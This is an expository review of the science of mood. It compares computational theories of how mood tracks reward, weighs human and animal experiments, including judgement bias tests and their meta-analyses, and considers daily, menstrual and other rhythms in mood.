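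Players in these gambling games can see the odds, so they don't have to learn what to expect. The equation therefore can't show what happens to mood when someone's surroundings improve and she gets used to it.

### Three theories and one improvement

Suppose the reward for each attempt at a task rises permanently from 1 to 3. Three theories predict different moods.

In the momentum theory of Eldar and colleagues, mood is a running average of the agent's prediction errors. If an agent repeatedly receives a reward of 3, the first reward produces a large prediction error and the next a smaller one. Once the agent expects 3, its mood returns to neutral.

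The second theory, MAGNETO ("Mood As Global Net Expected Trade-Off"), comes from Mathias Pessiglione's group. In this theory, mood is a running average of reward minus cost, where cost includes time and effort. Mood stays high as long as the reward does. If the cost of each attempt also rose by 2, mood would not change.

The table gives both estimates when every learning rate is 0.5 and the attempts cost nothing.

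| Attempts since the rise | Level (MAGNETO) | Momentum |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 0 |
| **1** | 2 | 1 |
| **2** | 2.5 | 1 |
| **4** | 2.88 | 0.5 |
| **8** | 2.99 | 0.06 |

Daniel Bennett, Guy Davidson and Yael Niv proposed the third theory in 2022. They describe mood as integrated advantage, a running total of the advantages of the agent's actions, in which older actions gradually count for less. An action's advantage is how much more reward it brings than the agent's usual behaviour in that situation. Suppose a woman has two options that each give a reward of 1, and she picks each half the time. If both rewards rise to 3, her choice makes no difference, so her advantage is 0 and her mood should stay the same. If only one rises to 3, her usual behaviour brings 2 on average, and she has an advantage of 1 each time she picks the better option. Her mood should improve while she is learning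 to prefer it. Once she always picks it, her usual behaviour brings 3 and her advantage is 0 again.

The theories also differ in what mood does. For Eldar and colleagues, it colours the next outcome, so that

perceived reward = actual reward + f × mood,

where f is the strength of the colouring. This helps when rewards keep rising, as in spring. If every visit to a tree yields one more fruit than the last, an agent with a learning rate of 0.5 and no mood always expects 2 fruits too few. With f = 0.5 it eventually expects only 1 too few, because its good mood makes each harvest seem bigger than it is.

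The same colouring makes the agent expect too much after reward stops rising. In the example where reward goes from 1 to 3, an agent with f = 0.5 expects nearly 3.4 after four attempts. The reward of 3 then falls short of its expectation, and by the seventh attempt its mood is slightly below neutral. Eldar and colleagues suggest that when colouring is strong and expectations adjust slowly, such mood swings can sustain themselves without any change in the surroundings, as may happen in people with bipolar disorder.

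In MAGNETO, mood affects decisions directly. A good mood makes the agent more willing to accept any drawback for a larger reward, even before it sees any new outcomes.

### Changing people's moods on purpose

To find out what mood does, experimenters have to change it by means unrelated to the decisions they are studying. Eldar and Niv did so with the wheel of fortune, and the effect of the spin on people's later choices between slot machines is good evidence for colouring. People made these choices after playing both sets of machines, so a general readiness to gamble would not have favoured either set. Brain scans showed that the spin also changed the striatum's response to later rewards, which supports the same conclusion, though there were only 13 people in each group. Both results come from people with unstable emotions.

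The wheel's effect on mood is hard to explain with the advantage theory, because where the wheel stopped changed how these people felt even though nobody's skill or choice affected it. A defender of the theory could reply that people take some credit for luck.

In *Mood fluctuations shift cost–benefit tradeoffs in economic decisions*, Heerema, Carrillo and colleagues (2023) used a rigged quiz to change the moods of 102 people. In good spells the questions were easier, and half of the wrong answers got the smiling face and cheerful sound given for right ones. In bad spells the questions were harder, and every wrong answer got a frown and a buzz. People therefore seemed to succeed 76% of the time in good spells and 22% in bad ones, and their mood ratings rose and fell accordingly.

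After each question, participants chose between a small sum with no drawback and €30 with one. The drawback might be a 42% risk of losing €10 instead, a wait of nine months, a climb of five flights of stairs, or copying out 11 pages in a foreign language. A computer program kept adjusting the offers so that participants found them hard to choose between, because a small effect of mood should be easiest to detect in close choices.

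People took the costly option 5.1 percentage points more often in good spells than in bad ones. The difference ranged from 3.4 to 7.3 points across the four kinds of cost, though the weakest result could be due to chance. The overall difference was about as large when the same people came back two weeks later. The best-fitting model added a bonus to every costly option in proportion to the person's mood, whatever the size of the reward.

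This supports MAGNETO's claim that mood changes decisions directly, which Heerema and colleagues say the momentum theory would not predict. It doesn't show that mood follows average reward minus cost, because success in the quiz was unrelated to the offers. Two details also count against a single general setting. Shifts in willingness to wait and willingness to make an effort were correlated across people, but neither was related to shifts in risk-taking. And whether someone had just answered correctly affected their choice more than the mood they had reported beforehand, so part of the effect may be a short-lived emotion, though the earlier mood also had an effect of its own. One of two smaller pilot studies found no reliable effect of mood on choices. The other, which gave people a real stake in their choices, found an effect about as large as the main study's.

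The quiz also approximates a lasting rise in reward, since each good or bad spell kept the success rate roughly steady for 18 questions. If mood tracked momentum, its effect should start to fade during a spell as people got used to doing well or badly. Instead, the gap in choices between good and bad spells was widest in the last few questions, and mood ratings followed a similar course. This suggests that mood follows the level of reward more than its momentum. But no participant reported noticing that the easy and hard questions came in runs, so their expectations may never have caught up. If so, each success would have kept surprising them.

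Cecchi, Vinckier and colleagues (2022), in *Intracerebral mechanisms explaining the impact of incidental feedback on mood state*, gave a similar quiz to 30 epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains ahead of surgery. Between questions, the patients could accept or decline a bet on their own skill at stopping a moving ball inside a target. Those in a better mood accepted more often than the stakes and the difficulty would predict. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, was higher in good moods and went with more risk-taking. Activity in the anterior insula was higher in bad moods and went with less risk-taking. These recordings suggest how mood could affect choices, but they are equally compatible with mood following the level of reward or its rate of change.

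### Pleased to learn or pleased to win?

In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Bastien Blain and Rutledge used a car-racing game to separate the size of a reward from what people learned from it. Players could see each car's prize before betting, and the prize was unrelated to the car's chance of winning. Suppose a player thinks her car has an 80% chance of winning. If it wins, the result is 0.2 better than she predicted, whether the prize is 10 points or 40. The reward prediction error, however, is 2 points for the small prize and 8 for the large one. Only the 0.2 error helps her predict the next race.

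Happiness followed this first kind, the probability prediction error, even though the players took the size of the prizes into account when betting. Probability prediction errors explained 50% of the variation in happiness when the favourite stayed the same and 44% when it kept changing, compared with 38% and 39% for reward prediction errors.

Blain and Rutledge conclude that happiness depends on learning. Happiness seems to follow the signal that people learn from, which is positive for good news and negative for bad. It can't depend on how much people learn, because a surprising defeat is as informative as a surprising victory, and defeats made people unhappy. In the stable task, average happiness was 64 out of 100 after a win and 35 after a loss.

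Surprise may also have added little. When Blain and Rutledge's model included the player's estimate of her chances as well as her wins and losses, it explained 58% of the variation in the stable task and 62% in the volatile one. A model with only her wins and losses explained 57% and 63%. There was weak evidence in the stable task that players enjoyed a win less when they had expected it, and none in the volatile task.

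The results suit the advantage theory at least as well. A win meant that the player had picked the right car, while the size of the prize was pure luck. If mood reflects the success of one's own actions, it makes sense that people cared about being right and not about the 40 points. Experimenters could test this by assigning people a car in some races. People would learn as much about the cars from those races and win the same prizes, but they could take no credit for the result.

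### What survives a second test

*Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* (Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models like these measure anything stable. It tested 163 healthy volunteers with a lottery, the rigged quiz and a new set of puzzles, and most of them were tested again two weeks later. In each puzzle, the volunteer chose which of three items came next in a series. All three could be justified, so the experimenters could decide in advance who would be "right" and when.

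They first simulated participants' mood ratings using known settings, then checked whether fitting the models to those ratings would recover the settings. The fits recovered baseline mood and sensitivity to outcomes well, but not the strength of colouring, the effect of mood on how good the next outcome seems. The correlation between the true and recovered strength of colouring was never above 0.65 with perfectly accurate ratings, and fell below 0.40 with realistic noise. Colouring is hard to detect because slow forgetting of past events also makes a person's mood depend on her previous mood.

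The results from the real volunteers were similar. Baseline mood was fairly stable across the two weeks in the quiz and the puzzles, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.46, and sensitivity to outcomes was stable in all three tasks (0.49 to 0.62). The strength of colouring showed little or no consistency. Its average was indistinguishable from zero, whereas Cecchi and colleagues had found a clearly positive one in their patients. Yet the model that fitted the volunteers best did include colouring. A good mood may have made the next success feel better for some of them, as the momentum theory predicts, and less good for others. Alternatively, the colouring term may only have compensated for errors in the forgetting factor.

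Many experimenters ask about mood only every few trials and estimate the missing ratings by drawing a line between the answers. Carrillo and colleagues found that this favours complicated models even when a simple one produced the data. *Neuro-computational account of how mood fluctuations arise and affect decision making*, an earlier quiz study, used ratings estimated this way, so its support for a more complicated model of mood is less secure.

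The best model also left out expectations. Volunteers' moods followed their results, and knowing what they had expected didn't improve the predictions. This favours level over momentum, but not decisively, because in the quiz and the puzzles the researchers had only rough measures of what each person expected. In the lottery they knew the expected value exactly and still found no effect, contrary to most earlier work. Carrillo and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they suspect the extra decision that people had to make between seeing each result and rating their mood. In the game used by Wang and colleagues, where expectations did matter, people rated their mood without that interruption. If a few seconds' distraction is enough to remove the effect of surprise, then surprise may affect only the brief emotion that follows a result, while mood reflects how things have gone.

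There was also some evidence that people's own success matters. Mood correlated more strongly with the last three results in the quiz and the puzzles (averages of 0.21 and 0.24) than in the lottery (0.08), where people had less control. But in the quiz and the puzzles, each answer was also followed by a face and a sound, so control may not fully explain the difference. All these correlations are low, and for almost half of the people in the lottery, the best model did no better than a straight line that didn't depend on the results.

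### Depression and anxiety pull in different directions

Depressed people are often anxious too, which makes it hard to tell how either condition affects mood. Wang and colleagues therefore split people's answers to 128 questionnaire items into three unrelated scores. The first measured the general distress that depression and anxiety share. The second measured what is particular to depression, chiefly loss of pleasure, and the third what is particular to anxiety, such as bodily tension and worry. Of the 2,043 participants, 901 only filled in questionnaires, to check that this split made sense. The other 1,026 people from the general population and 116 patients with depression, anxiety or bipolar disorder also played a gambling game and rated their happiness as they played. The researchers then fitted the happiness equation, with an extra term because mood tends to drift during such tasks.

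| | General population | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| **Depression-specific score** | Weaker mood response to prediction errors | Weaker response |
| **Anxiety-specific score** | Slightly stronger response | No clear relation |
| **General distress** | Lower baseline mood | Lower baseline mood |

The result for depression is firmer, since it appeared in each of three groups from the general population and again in the patients. The effect is still small, with the depression-specific score accounting for about 5% of the differences in how strongly the patients' mood responded. The result for anxiety depends on pooling the three groups, which gave a correlation of only about 0.08. Wang and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,226 patients to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small.

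People also differ in how they use a rating scale. Someone who keeps the slider near the middle will appear to have a steady mood and weak responses, whatever she feels. Wang and colleagues reanalysed two other datasets and found no sign that this explained their results, but they still recommend designs that control for it better.

These findings roughly fit Nettle and Bateson's scheme, in which depressed mood dulls responses and anxious mood sharpens them. They fit less well with the momentum theory's vicious circle, in which depression builds up through ever stronger disappointments, because people with more depression-specific symptoms had steadier moods. The theory might still apply to people whose moods swing widely, such as the emotionally unstable participants in the wheel-of-fortune experiment.

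Parts of the equation other than the response to surprise may also go wrong. *Mood computational mechanisms underlying increased risk behavior in adolescent suicidal patients* (Wang, Nan and colleagues, 2026) reports a gambling study that compared 58 adolescent inpatients who had suicidal thoughts or behaviour with 25 who didn't and with 118 healthy adolescents. Guaranteed rewards raised mood less in the first group than in the others, and the less they raised a patient's mood, the more the patient gambled. A guaranteed reward involves no prediction error in the equation, so this is a weaker response to reward itself.

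### Minutes and weeks

All these ratings cover minutes, whereas everyday moods can last for days or weeks. In the quiz, Carrillo and colleagues estimated an average forgetting factor of 0.78, so a result lost nine tenths of its influence after about nine questions, or three minutes if each question, with its choice and rating, takes 20 seconds. For an event to keep a tenth of its influence after a week, the factor would have to be about 0.99992. Carrillo and colleagues say it is not yet known whether changes over minutes help to explain clinical mood swings that last for weeks or months.

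One argument that they do is that the measurements are related to depression. But much of that relation is with the baseline, w₀, which is lower in people with more general distress and is one of the few quantities that stayed fairly stable over two weeks. The equation treats the baseline as a constant, so it doesn't explain the part that most resembles a lasting mood. Experiments on prediction errors mostly concern short-term changes around that baseline. The baseline could itself be an average of experience, built up in the same way over months, but a session of an hour or two can't show that.

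Events outside the laboratory provide some evidence about longer periods. Eldar and colleagues point out that people's happiness eventually returns to its usual level even after they win the lottery, which they take as a sign that mood fades once expectations have caught up. This seems to count against the idea that mood follows the level of reward, since the winners are still rich. However, MAGNETO can explain this, because a jackpot adds to someone's reserves without making her daily efforts any more rewarding. Exam results resemble the experiments more closely. Blain and Rutledge cite a study in which students' emotions depended on how their marks compared with their predictions, but an emotion about a mark need not spread to anything else.

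A permanent pay rise would be a better test, because it is a real version of the step from 1 to 3. Researchers could ask people about their mood every day for some months before and after a rise, and offer them unrelated choices involving effort or risk. If mood follows the level of reward, people's mood and their willingness to make an effort or take risks should stay higher for as long as the work is no harder. If mood follows momentum, both should rise at first and then fade as people get used to the money. The advantage theory predicts that only people who earned the rise by starting to do something differently should feel better at all, which researchers could test by comparing them with people whose whole industry got a rise.

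## Do judgement bias tests reveal this estimate in animals?

Researchers have to infer an animal's mood from its behaviour. The judgement bias test does this by presenting a cue that might mean something good or something bad. If mood is an estimate of how favourable the environment is, an animal that has lived in bad conditions should be more likely to treat the cue as bad.

### The first test

Nettle and Bateson credit the first test on animals, in 2004, to Harding, Paul and Mendl, who trained rats with two tones. After one tone, a rat could press a lever to get a food pellet. After the other, it had to leave the lever alone to avoid 30 seconds of unpleasant white noise.

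Once the rats could tell the tones apart, some stayed in their usual housing and the rest moved to unpredictable housing. There the experimenters did something unpleasant at random times, up to twice a day, such as tilting the cage, leaving the bedding damp or putting in a strange rat. After nine days, the experimenters began to play tones pitched between the two the rats knew. These brought neither food nor noise, and the experimenters recorded whether each rat pressed and how quickly.

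Rats in unpredictable housing were slower to press after the food tone and the tones closest to it. They also tended to press less often, though this could be due to chance. Brydges et al. (2011) summarise the result cautiously, as here, whereas Nettle and Bateson say without qualification that the rats were less likely to respond. The published statistics imply that the two groups had only nine rats in total.

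The threshold model predicts a result of this kind. Let p be the rat's prior probability that a tone means food, and let L be how many times more likely the sound it heard is if the food tone is playing than if the noise tone is. If food is worth G to the rat and the noise does it harm C, it should press when

L × p/(1 − p) > C/G.

Suppose G and C are equal. A rat with p = 0.5 should press whenever L is above 1. If a bad week lowers p to 0.4, it should press only when L is above 1.5, so it will now ignore tones slightly more like the food tone than the other tone. It should still press after the food tone itself, for which L is very large. In the drift diffusion model of Trimmer and colleagues, a low expectation moves the boundary for approaching further away, so an animal takes longer to reach it. This can explain why the rats were slow even after the food tone.

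With only one lever, the test can't show which of Nettle and Bateson's two thresholds has moved. A rat may not press the lever because it needs stronger evidence of food before it acts, as in depressed mood, or because weaker evidence of noise is enough to make it hold back, as in anxious mood.

Nettle and Bateson dislike the usual name for the result, "cognitive bias". "Cognitive" may claim too much, because an animal can shift a threshold without any complex thought. "Bias" implies a mistake, and they point out that a tone between the two trained ones has no correct answer. That is true, but the rat can still be wrong about its prospects. A tilted cage is no evidence about which tone will play next, so a rat that knew how often each tone occurred would do best to ignore its housing. Its caution makes sense only if bad conditions in one place usually go with bad conditions in another. This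 possible mistake is also what makes the result interesting, because it suggests that the housing affected an unrelated decision.

### What happened when others repeated it

*Optimism, pessimism and judgement bias in animals* (Lagisz, Zidar and colleagues, 2020) combined studies that improved or worsened animals' circumstances without drugs, mostly by stressing them or enriching their cages. *Pharmacological manipulations of judgement bias* (Neville, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2020) combined studies of drugs that improve or worsen mood in people. Both papers measured effects in standard deviations and counted an effect as positive if the animals expected to be in a better state were more optimistic.

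| | Changed circumstances | Drugs |
|---|---|---|
| **Studies** | 71 | 20 |
| **Effect sizes** | 459 | 557 |
| **Species** | 22 | 5 |
| **Average effect (95% confidence interval)** | 0.20 (0.03 to 0.37) | 0.24 (−0.05 to 0.53) |
| **Heterogeneity (I²)** | 76% | 90% |

An effect of 0.20 is small. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen animal from the better conditions will be more optimistic than one from the worse conditions about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. I² is the share of the variation in results that sampling error can't explain, and its high value suggests that the true effect differs a great deal between studies. In Lagisz and colleagues' analysis, the animals' sex and the design of the task explained only about 7% of the variation.

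Those averages include responses to the trained cues, where the theory predicts little effect. Lagisz and colleagues found an effect of 0.25 at the middle cue, 0.30 at the cue nearer the bad one, and only 0.06 at the good cue. When they used only the largest difference in the expected direction from each comparison, the average rose to about 0.6. But the largest differences also tend to contain the largest errors, so 0.6 is probably too high.

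The average effect of the drugs could be due to chance. It became reliable across all cues (0.40) only after Neville and colleagues left out three studies of drugs that act on the adrenergic system, which includes the brain's norepinephrine. These drugs, which included the antidepressant reboxetine, had made animals more pessimistic. Neville and colleagues give reasons for the exclusion, including that such drugs can cause anxiety and depression as side effects, but they decided on it after seeing the results. They also warn that a drug might change an animal's choices without changing its mood. Drugs expected to worsen mood had a much larger effect than drugs expected to improve it.

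Most single experiments are too small to show effects of this size. Lagisz and colleagues recommend at least 50 animals per group to detect an effect of 0.4. For an 80% chance of detecting that effect, the usual formula for comparing two separate groups gives about 100 per group, and about 400 for an effect of 0.2. Neither review found signs that journals had favoured positive results, which gives some reason to trust the average effect. On the evidence so far, better conditions make animals somewhat more optimistic, but one animal's score is weak evidence of the conditions it has lived in.

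### What the bees add

The 22 species range from bees to monkeys, but 56 of the 71 studies used mammals, and Lagisz and colleagues say their conclusions are less informative about invertebrates. Nettle and Bateson include honeybees among the animals that show the effect. If shaking makes a bee more likely to treat an ambiguous smell as bad, the shift doesn't require a mammal's brain.

The result in bees makes it more plausible that something like mood is ancient, but it also makes the test weaker evidence of a sophisticated estimate. A very simple mechanism that lowered every response to food after a disturbance would produce the same result in bees, and perhaps in rats.

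Paul and Mendl describe a definition of emotion that is meant to cover even fruit flies. It requires a state to be positive or negative, vary in strength, persist and generalise. The honeybee result concerns whether the state is positive or negative and whether it generalises. To show that the bees had a mood, experimenters would also need to show that more shaking had a larger effect and that the effect outlasted the immediate alarm.

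### Less food, or less interest in food?

A rat might press less because it values food less, even if it expects just as much of it. In the earlier equation, a rat with p = 0.4 needs L to be above 1.5, and so does a rat that still has p = 0.5 but values food a third less than before. Both rats will press after the same sounds, so we can't tell from their choices whether p or the value of food has changed.

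The 2004 experimenters therefore checked how fast the rats ate, how much sugar solution they drank, how much they explored and whether they lost weight. None of these differed between the groups, but with nine rats only a very large difference would have been detectable. The weak effect at trained food cues in the meta-analysis doesn't rule out a loss of interest in food either, because an animal with a modest loss would still respond to a clear signal.

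An active-choice task gives a better answer. Parker, Paul and colleagues (2014), in *Housing conditions affect rat responses to two types of ambiguity*, trained 16 rats to press one lever after a tone that signalled two pellets and a different lever after a tone that signalled one. A wrong press brought nothing. Let q be the probability, given what the rat heard, that the tone is the two-pellet one, and let v be the value of a pellet. The two-pellet lever is worth q × 2v on average, and the other is worth (1 − q) × v. The rat should choose the two-pellet lever whenever q is above 1/3, whatever v is. A rat that has lost half its interest in food should therefore make the same choices as before, unless it has lost interest mainly in the second pellet.

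The same design also controls for general activity. In the original test, anything that makes a rat livelier also makes it look more optimistic. This is a particular problem for theories of mood, because in Niv and colleagues' model a higher average reward rate should speed up every action. A rat from a good cage might run to the lever sooner without interpreting the tone any differently. Nguyen, Guo and Homberg (2020), in *Cognitive Bias Under Adverse and Rewarding Conditions*, warn that other factors easily affect response times, and doubt whether tests of how fast rodents approach a location measure judgement at all.

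If activity were responsible for the whole effect, the effect should disappear when both options require a press. Lagisz and colleagues found an average effect of 0.43 in active-choice tasks and 0.15 in tasks where the animal either responds or holds back. The difference could be due to chance, but the activity explanation predicts the opposite. In *Assessing animal affect*, Jones, Neville and colleagues (2018) developed another design in which a rat starts each trial by putting its nose into a food trough. A rat that has just triggered the tone itself is less likely to ignore it from lack of interest.

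### When the better test gave the opposite result

In Parker and colleagues' experiment, eight rats spent 28 days in unpredictable housing and eight stayed in ordinary housing. The rats in ordinary housing made the more pessimistic choices. They also behaved more anxiously in an open arena and in a raised maze with some unprotected arms.

The other anxiety tests make this less damaging to the judgement bias test. If the disruptions left the rats less anxious, perhaps by relieving the monotony of the cage, the test ranked the two groups correctly and the experimenters were wrong about which housing was worse. But a similar treatment was supposed to have produced a bad mood in the original study. If researchers decide which housing was bad after seeing the results, no result can count against the test.

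Paul and Mendl define a reward as anything an animal will work to get, and a punisher as anything it will work to escape or avoid. Experimenters could use this definition to decide which treatment should be worse before they test the animals' judgement. For example, they could let rats press a lever to leave the unpredictable cage or to get into it. Lagisz and colleagues used this criterion only when the original experimenters hadn't already said which treatment should be worse, so their average depends partly on those experimenters' guesses.

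### Unrewarded tones and altered hearing

Since the ambiguous tones never bring food, a rat may learn to ignore them. The rats in the first study heard them in ten sessions, so one group may have looked more pessimistic because it learned this faster. Active choice helps here too, because neither lever brings food after these tones and the rat has no reason to switch. Parker and colleagues also stopped rewarding a quarter of correct presses during the later training, so that the rats would learn less from a missing pellet. *A Review of Translational Behavioral Assays in Depression Research* describes a human version in which the ambiguous tones sometimes bring an outcome. Lagisz and colleagues found too few animal studies that do this to tell whether it matters.

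Stress might also change how well an animal hears. A rat that had trouble telling the tones apart would press less after the food tone and more after the noise tone, whereas a pessimistic rat should press less after both. This difference is hard to see in the original test because rats that already rarely press after the noise tone can't press much less.

If the high tone always meant more food, a change in perceived pitch could look like a change in mood. Parker and colleagues avoided this by varying which tone meant the larger reward. They also played both trained tones at once, reasoning that a rat would choose according to the tone that caught its attention. Housing affected choices in this test too, so it may alter what a rat notices as well as what it expects.

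### What models can separate

Statistical models can separate expectation from value if choices are partly random. A rat that cares less about every outcome will choose more erratically, but the tone at which it makes each choice half the time won't change. If a rat expects less reward, that tone will be closer to the food tone. Neville and colleagues cite an analysis in which prior expectations and sensitivity to reward and punishment both helped explain differences in judgement bias, so an optimistic score may reflect either.

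The drift diffusion model has a related distinction between the boundaries and the drift rate, which is how fast the evidence moves the tally towards one answer. If mood sets the boundaries, as Trimmer and colleagues propose, it needn't change the drift rate. *A Review of Translational Behavioral Assays in Depression Research* reports a study in which people with mood or anxiety disorders chose the high-reward response less often after a middle tone, and had a lower drift rate towards that response. The review describes drift rate as the amount of prior evidence a person needs, but that describes a boundary better. A lower drift rate suggests that the tone itself seemed less promising to these people, which doesn't fit easily with a theory in which mood acts only as a prior.

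In another human study in the same review, more anxious people were more inclined to avoid an unpleasant sound than to try for money when the tone was ambiguous. The link remained after the researchers allowed for depressed mood. This supports the idea that the test responds to expectations of threat, though a correlation with a questionnaire can't show how those expectations arose.

### An estimate or an after-effect of stress?

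Even a perfect measure of pessimism wouldn't show that an animal had been keeping track of its surroundings, because stress might leave hormones in the blood that make any animal cautious for a while. Neville and colleagues' review includes an experiment in which corticosterone, a stress hormone, made chickens more pessimistic even though the dose gave them no information about their environment. The body might use the hormone to store its estimate, as it may use fat to store a record of past feeding, but the hormone might equally be part of a crude response to stress that fades on a fixed schedule.

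Enrichment studies help somewhat, because an after-effect of stress doesn't obviously explain why animals become more optimistic when their cages improve. *Modelling cognitive affective biases in major depressive disorder using rodents* describes a strain of rats bred for helplessness that were pessimistic at first and became more optimistic after moving to enriched cages. Learning that the ambiguous locations held no food should have made them more pessimistic. But a bare laboratory cage may itself be stressful, in which case enrichment would work by removing stress.

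If animals track reward, their optimism should rise with each increase in the amount of reward they have had. Experimenters could test this by rewarding four groups of rats on 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of attempts in one place, then testing their judgement in another. Existing evidence is poor. Lagisz and colleagues couldn't compare the strength of different treatments, because treatments such as tilted cages and new toys can't be measured on a common scale. Among the drugs, larger differences in dose went with slightly smaller effects.

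Nettle and Bateson note that if mood follows the direction of change, two poor outcomes followed by a good one should affect it differently from a good one followed by two poor ones. A plain average would be the same for both sequences. But an average that gives more weight to recent events would also be higher after the sequence that ends well, so this comparison alone can't show whether mood follows level or momentum. Lasting changes are a better guide, because if mood followed momentum, their effects should fade as the animals got used to their new conditions. Most of the effects that Lagisz and colleagues collected came from treatments lasting days or weeks, and these were not reliably weaker than the effects of brief treatments.

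Sensitivity to autocorrelation, the tendency of good and bad days to come in runs, would be harder to explain as an after-effect of stress. Suppose two groups of rats have equal numbers of good and bad days, in runs averaging ten days for one group and in random order for the other. Both groups then have the same final few days, ending with a bad one. A rat that has learned its group's pattern should estimate the chance of a good day tomorrow at 10% in the first group and 50% in the second, so only the first group should become much more pessimistic. Lingering stress should affect both groups about equally. A running average with a fixed learning rate should also change about equally in both, so a null result would count against an estimate that learns the pattern but wouldn't rule out this simpler kind. Neither meta-analysis compared animals by how predictable their past had been.

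A favourability estimate should transfer to new cues. Experimenters could test the same rats with tones, smells and locations, and see whether those that become more pessimistic on one test also do so on the others. Hormones could also affect every test, so it would help to vary which places have good and bad days together. Suppose rooms A and B always do, while room C changes independently. After a bad day in A, a rat that has learned this should expect less in B but not in C. A rat with a single general mood, or one that was still stressed, would expect less in both.

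## How much of mood follows internal rhythms instead of events?

The experiments described so far tested whether changing what happens to animals or people changes their mood. But mood can also change without any particular event. In everyday life, people's positive mood usually climbs from early morning until about noon and drops after about nine in the evening, though the time of the peak varies from person to person. If something inside the body produces this pattern, a person's successes and failures can't explain all of her mood, and the theory that mood is an estimate built from experience is at best incomplete.

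The daily pattern in mood could come from internal rhythms or from events, because events also follow a daily schedule. People commute in the morning, see their friends in the evening and are tired at night.

### Separating the body clock from the day's events

One way to remove the influence of a daily schedule is a constant routine, in which researchers keep conditions the same for more than a day. In *Endogenous circadian rhythms in mood and well-being*, Scheer and Chellappa (2023) kept 19 healthy adults awake for 32 hours. The participants lay half upright in dim light with no way to tell the time. Every hour, they ate a snack of the same size and rated their mood. Because conditions stayed the same, any daily rhythm in the ratings should have come from the body.

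Mood followed a daily rhythm, with anxious and depressed feelings worst at about 8 to 9 a.m. and mood best in the evening. Mental fatigue and physical discomfort varied more and were worst at about 6 to 8 a.m.

The timing of the rhythm is less certain than its existence. The participants usually woke at about 7:20 a.m., and the analysis left out the first five of the 32 hours. If the 32 hours started at that waking time, the ratings for 8 to 9 a.m. came only from the second morning, when people had been awake for about 25 hours. Scheer and Chellappa allowed for a steady decline in mood with time awake. But if mood falls faster towards the end of a sleepless night, some of that fall would look like part of the rhythm.

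Forced desynchrony deals with this problem by having people live on artificial days of, for example, 28 hours. The body clock can't adjust to a day that long and keeps a cycle close to 24 hours, so people wake about four hours later by their body clocks each artificial day. The two cycles realign after six artificial days. Researchers can then compare people who have been awake equally long but are at different points in the body clock's cycle.

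Scheer and Chellappa built on an experiment of this kind by Charles Czeisler and colleagues, in which 24 young people lived on days of 28 or 30 hours for about three to five weeks. Their mood varied with the body clock. Time awake had no reliable effect of its own, but at some body-clock times mood improved the longer people had been awake, and at others it got worse or stayed the same. In *Contrasting Effects of Sleep Restriction, Total Sleep Deprivation, and Sleep Timing* (Groeger, Lo and colleagues, 2022), 34 people lived on 28-hour days for a week. Positive moods fell and hostility rose when they slept at unusual times, and both changed more the further their sleep was from its normal time.

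*Subjective well-being is modulated by circadian phase, sleep pressure, age, and gender* (2009) used a third design, comparing 40 hours without sleep with 40 hours that included naps, in 16 younger and 16 older adults. As the title indicates, both the body clock and the need for sleep affected how people felt.

### How large is the daily rhythm?

*Nature's Clocks and Human Mood* (2009) reports that a 24-hour wave explained 13% of the variation in positive mood in everyday life. In a constant routine, the underlying rhythm in body temperature, which researchers use as a marker of the internal clock, explained 25%. If a sine wave explains 25% of the variation in ratings, the best and worst hours differ by about 1.4 standard deviations, which is a large swing.

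The two percentages could come from a rhythm of the same size, because everyday events add variation of their own and reduce the rhythm's share of the total. If so, everything else varied a little more than twice as much in everyday life as in the other setting.

Some of this rhythm may be in alertness rather than mood. Questionnaires on positive mood ask people how alert, attentive and active they feel, and Groeger and colleagues point out that sleepiness depends strongly on the body clock. But alertness probably does not explain all of it, since Scheer and Chellappa also found a rhythm in a score based on how sad, irritable, hostile and withdrawn people felt.

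Murray, Allen and Trinder (2002), in *Mood and the circadian system*, tested the idea that positive mood, but not negative mood, follows the body clock. This would fit Nettle and Bateson's separate thresholds for reward and threat. Later evidence fits the idea less well. *The Mind After Midnight* reports that negative feelings stay steady through the day but peak sharply at night, when positive feelings are at their lowest (between 1 and 4 a.m.). Anxious feelings also had a rhythm in Scheer and Chellappa's experiment.

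### Rhythms of hours, months and seasons

*Daily, weekly, seasonal and menstrual cycles in women's mood* (Pierson, Althoff and colleagues, 2021) analysed 241 million entries that 3.3 million women had made in a health-tracking app. The menstrual cycle affected most of the 15 aspects of mood, behaviour and bodily function studied more than the daily, weekly or seasonal cycle did. According to Scimex's *Periods affect women's moods more than weekends or even Christmas*, the menstrual cycle's effect on mood was 1.4 times that of the daily cycle, 3.3 times that of the weekly cycle and 1.7 times that of Christmas. Happiness fell before menstruation in all 87 countries compared.

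The comparison with the week is especially useful because weekends presumably affect mood through what people do on them. Events are also unlikely to explain the average menstrual pattern. Women's cycles don't coincide, so a national holiday or a cold spell affects women at every stage of the cycle. However, a woman who tracks her periods knows when to expect low mood, and may be more likely to notice and record it then.

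The app's seasonal pattern is harder to interpret. Everyone in a country has the same season, so we can't use the entries to separate an inner yearly rhythm from the effects of short days, bad weather and holidays. The daily pattern has the same problem, but researchers have also studied it in laboratory experiments.

*A highly tunable dopaminergic oscillator generates ultradian rhythms of behavioral arousal* (Blum, Zhu and colleagues, 2014) describes much shorter cycles in mice, with bursts of activity about every 4 hours that don't depend on the brain's main daily clock. Dopamine in the striatum rose and fell in time with these bursts. Disrupting the gene for the protein that clears dopamine away made the cycles longer, as did stimulant drugs, while an antipsychotic drug made them shorter. According to *Activity is a slave to many masters* (Steele and Mistlberger, 2015), dopamine neurons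 can generate cycles as long as 100 hours.

Niv and colleagues propose that the background level of dopamine represents the average reward rate. If that level rises by itself every four hours, a mouse should regularly behave as though its surroundings had improved when they hadn't. But Blum and colleagues measured how much the mice moved, and a mouse can be active without expecting anything good. Giving mice a judgement bias test at the high and low points of the cycle would show whether their expectations change as well.

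The psychiatrist Thomas Wehr reported in 2018 that some patients with bipolar disorder have regular mood cycles. The states they cycle through are real moods, but these patients' cycles are weak evidence of how mood changes in other people.

| Rhythm | What researchers measured | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Daily** | Ratings of mood, with events controlled | Strong that the body clock contributes, though the experiments are small |
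| **Menstrual** | Women's own records of mood | Strong that there is a pattern, weaker on its cause |
| **Seasonal** | Women's own records of mood | Weak as evidence of an inner rhythm |
| **4 to 100 hours, in mice** | Movement | Good for activity, none for mood |
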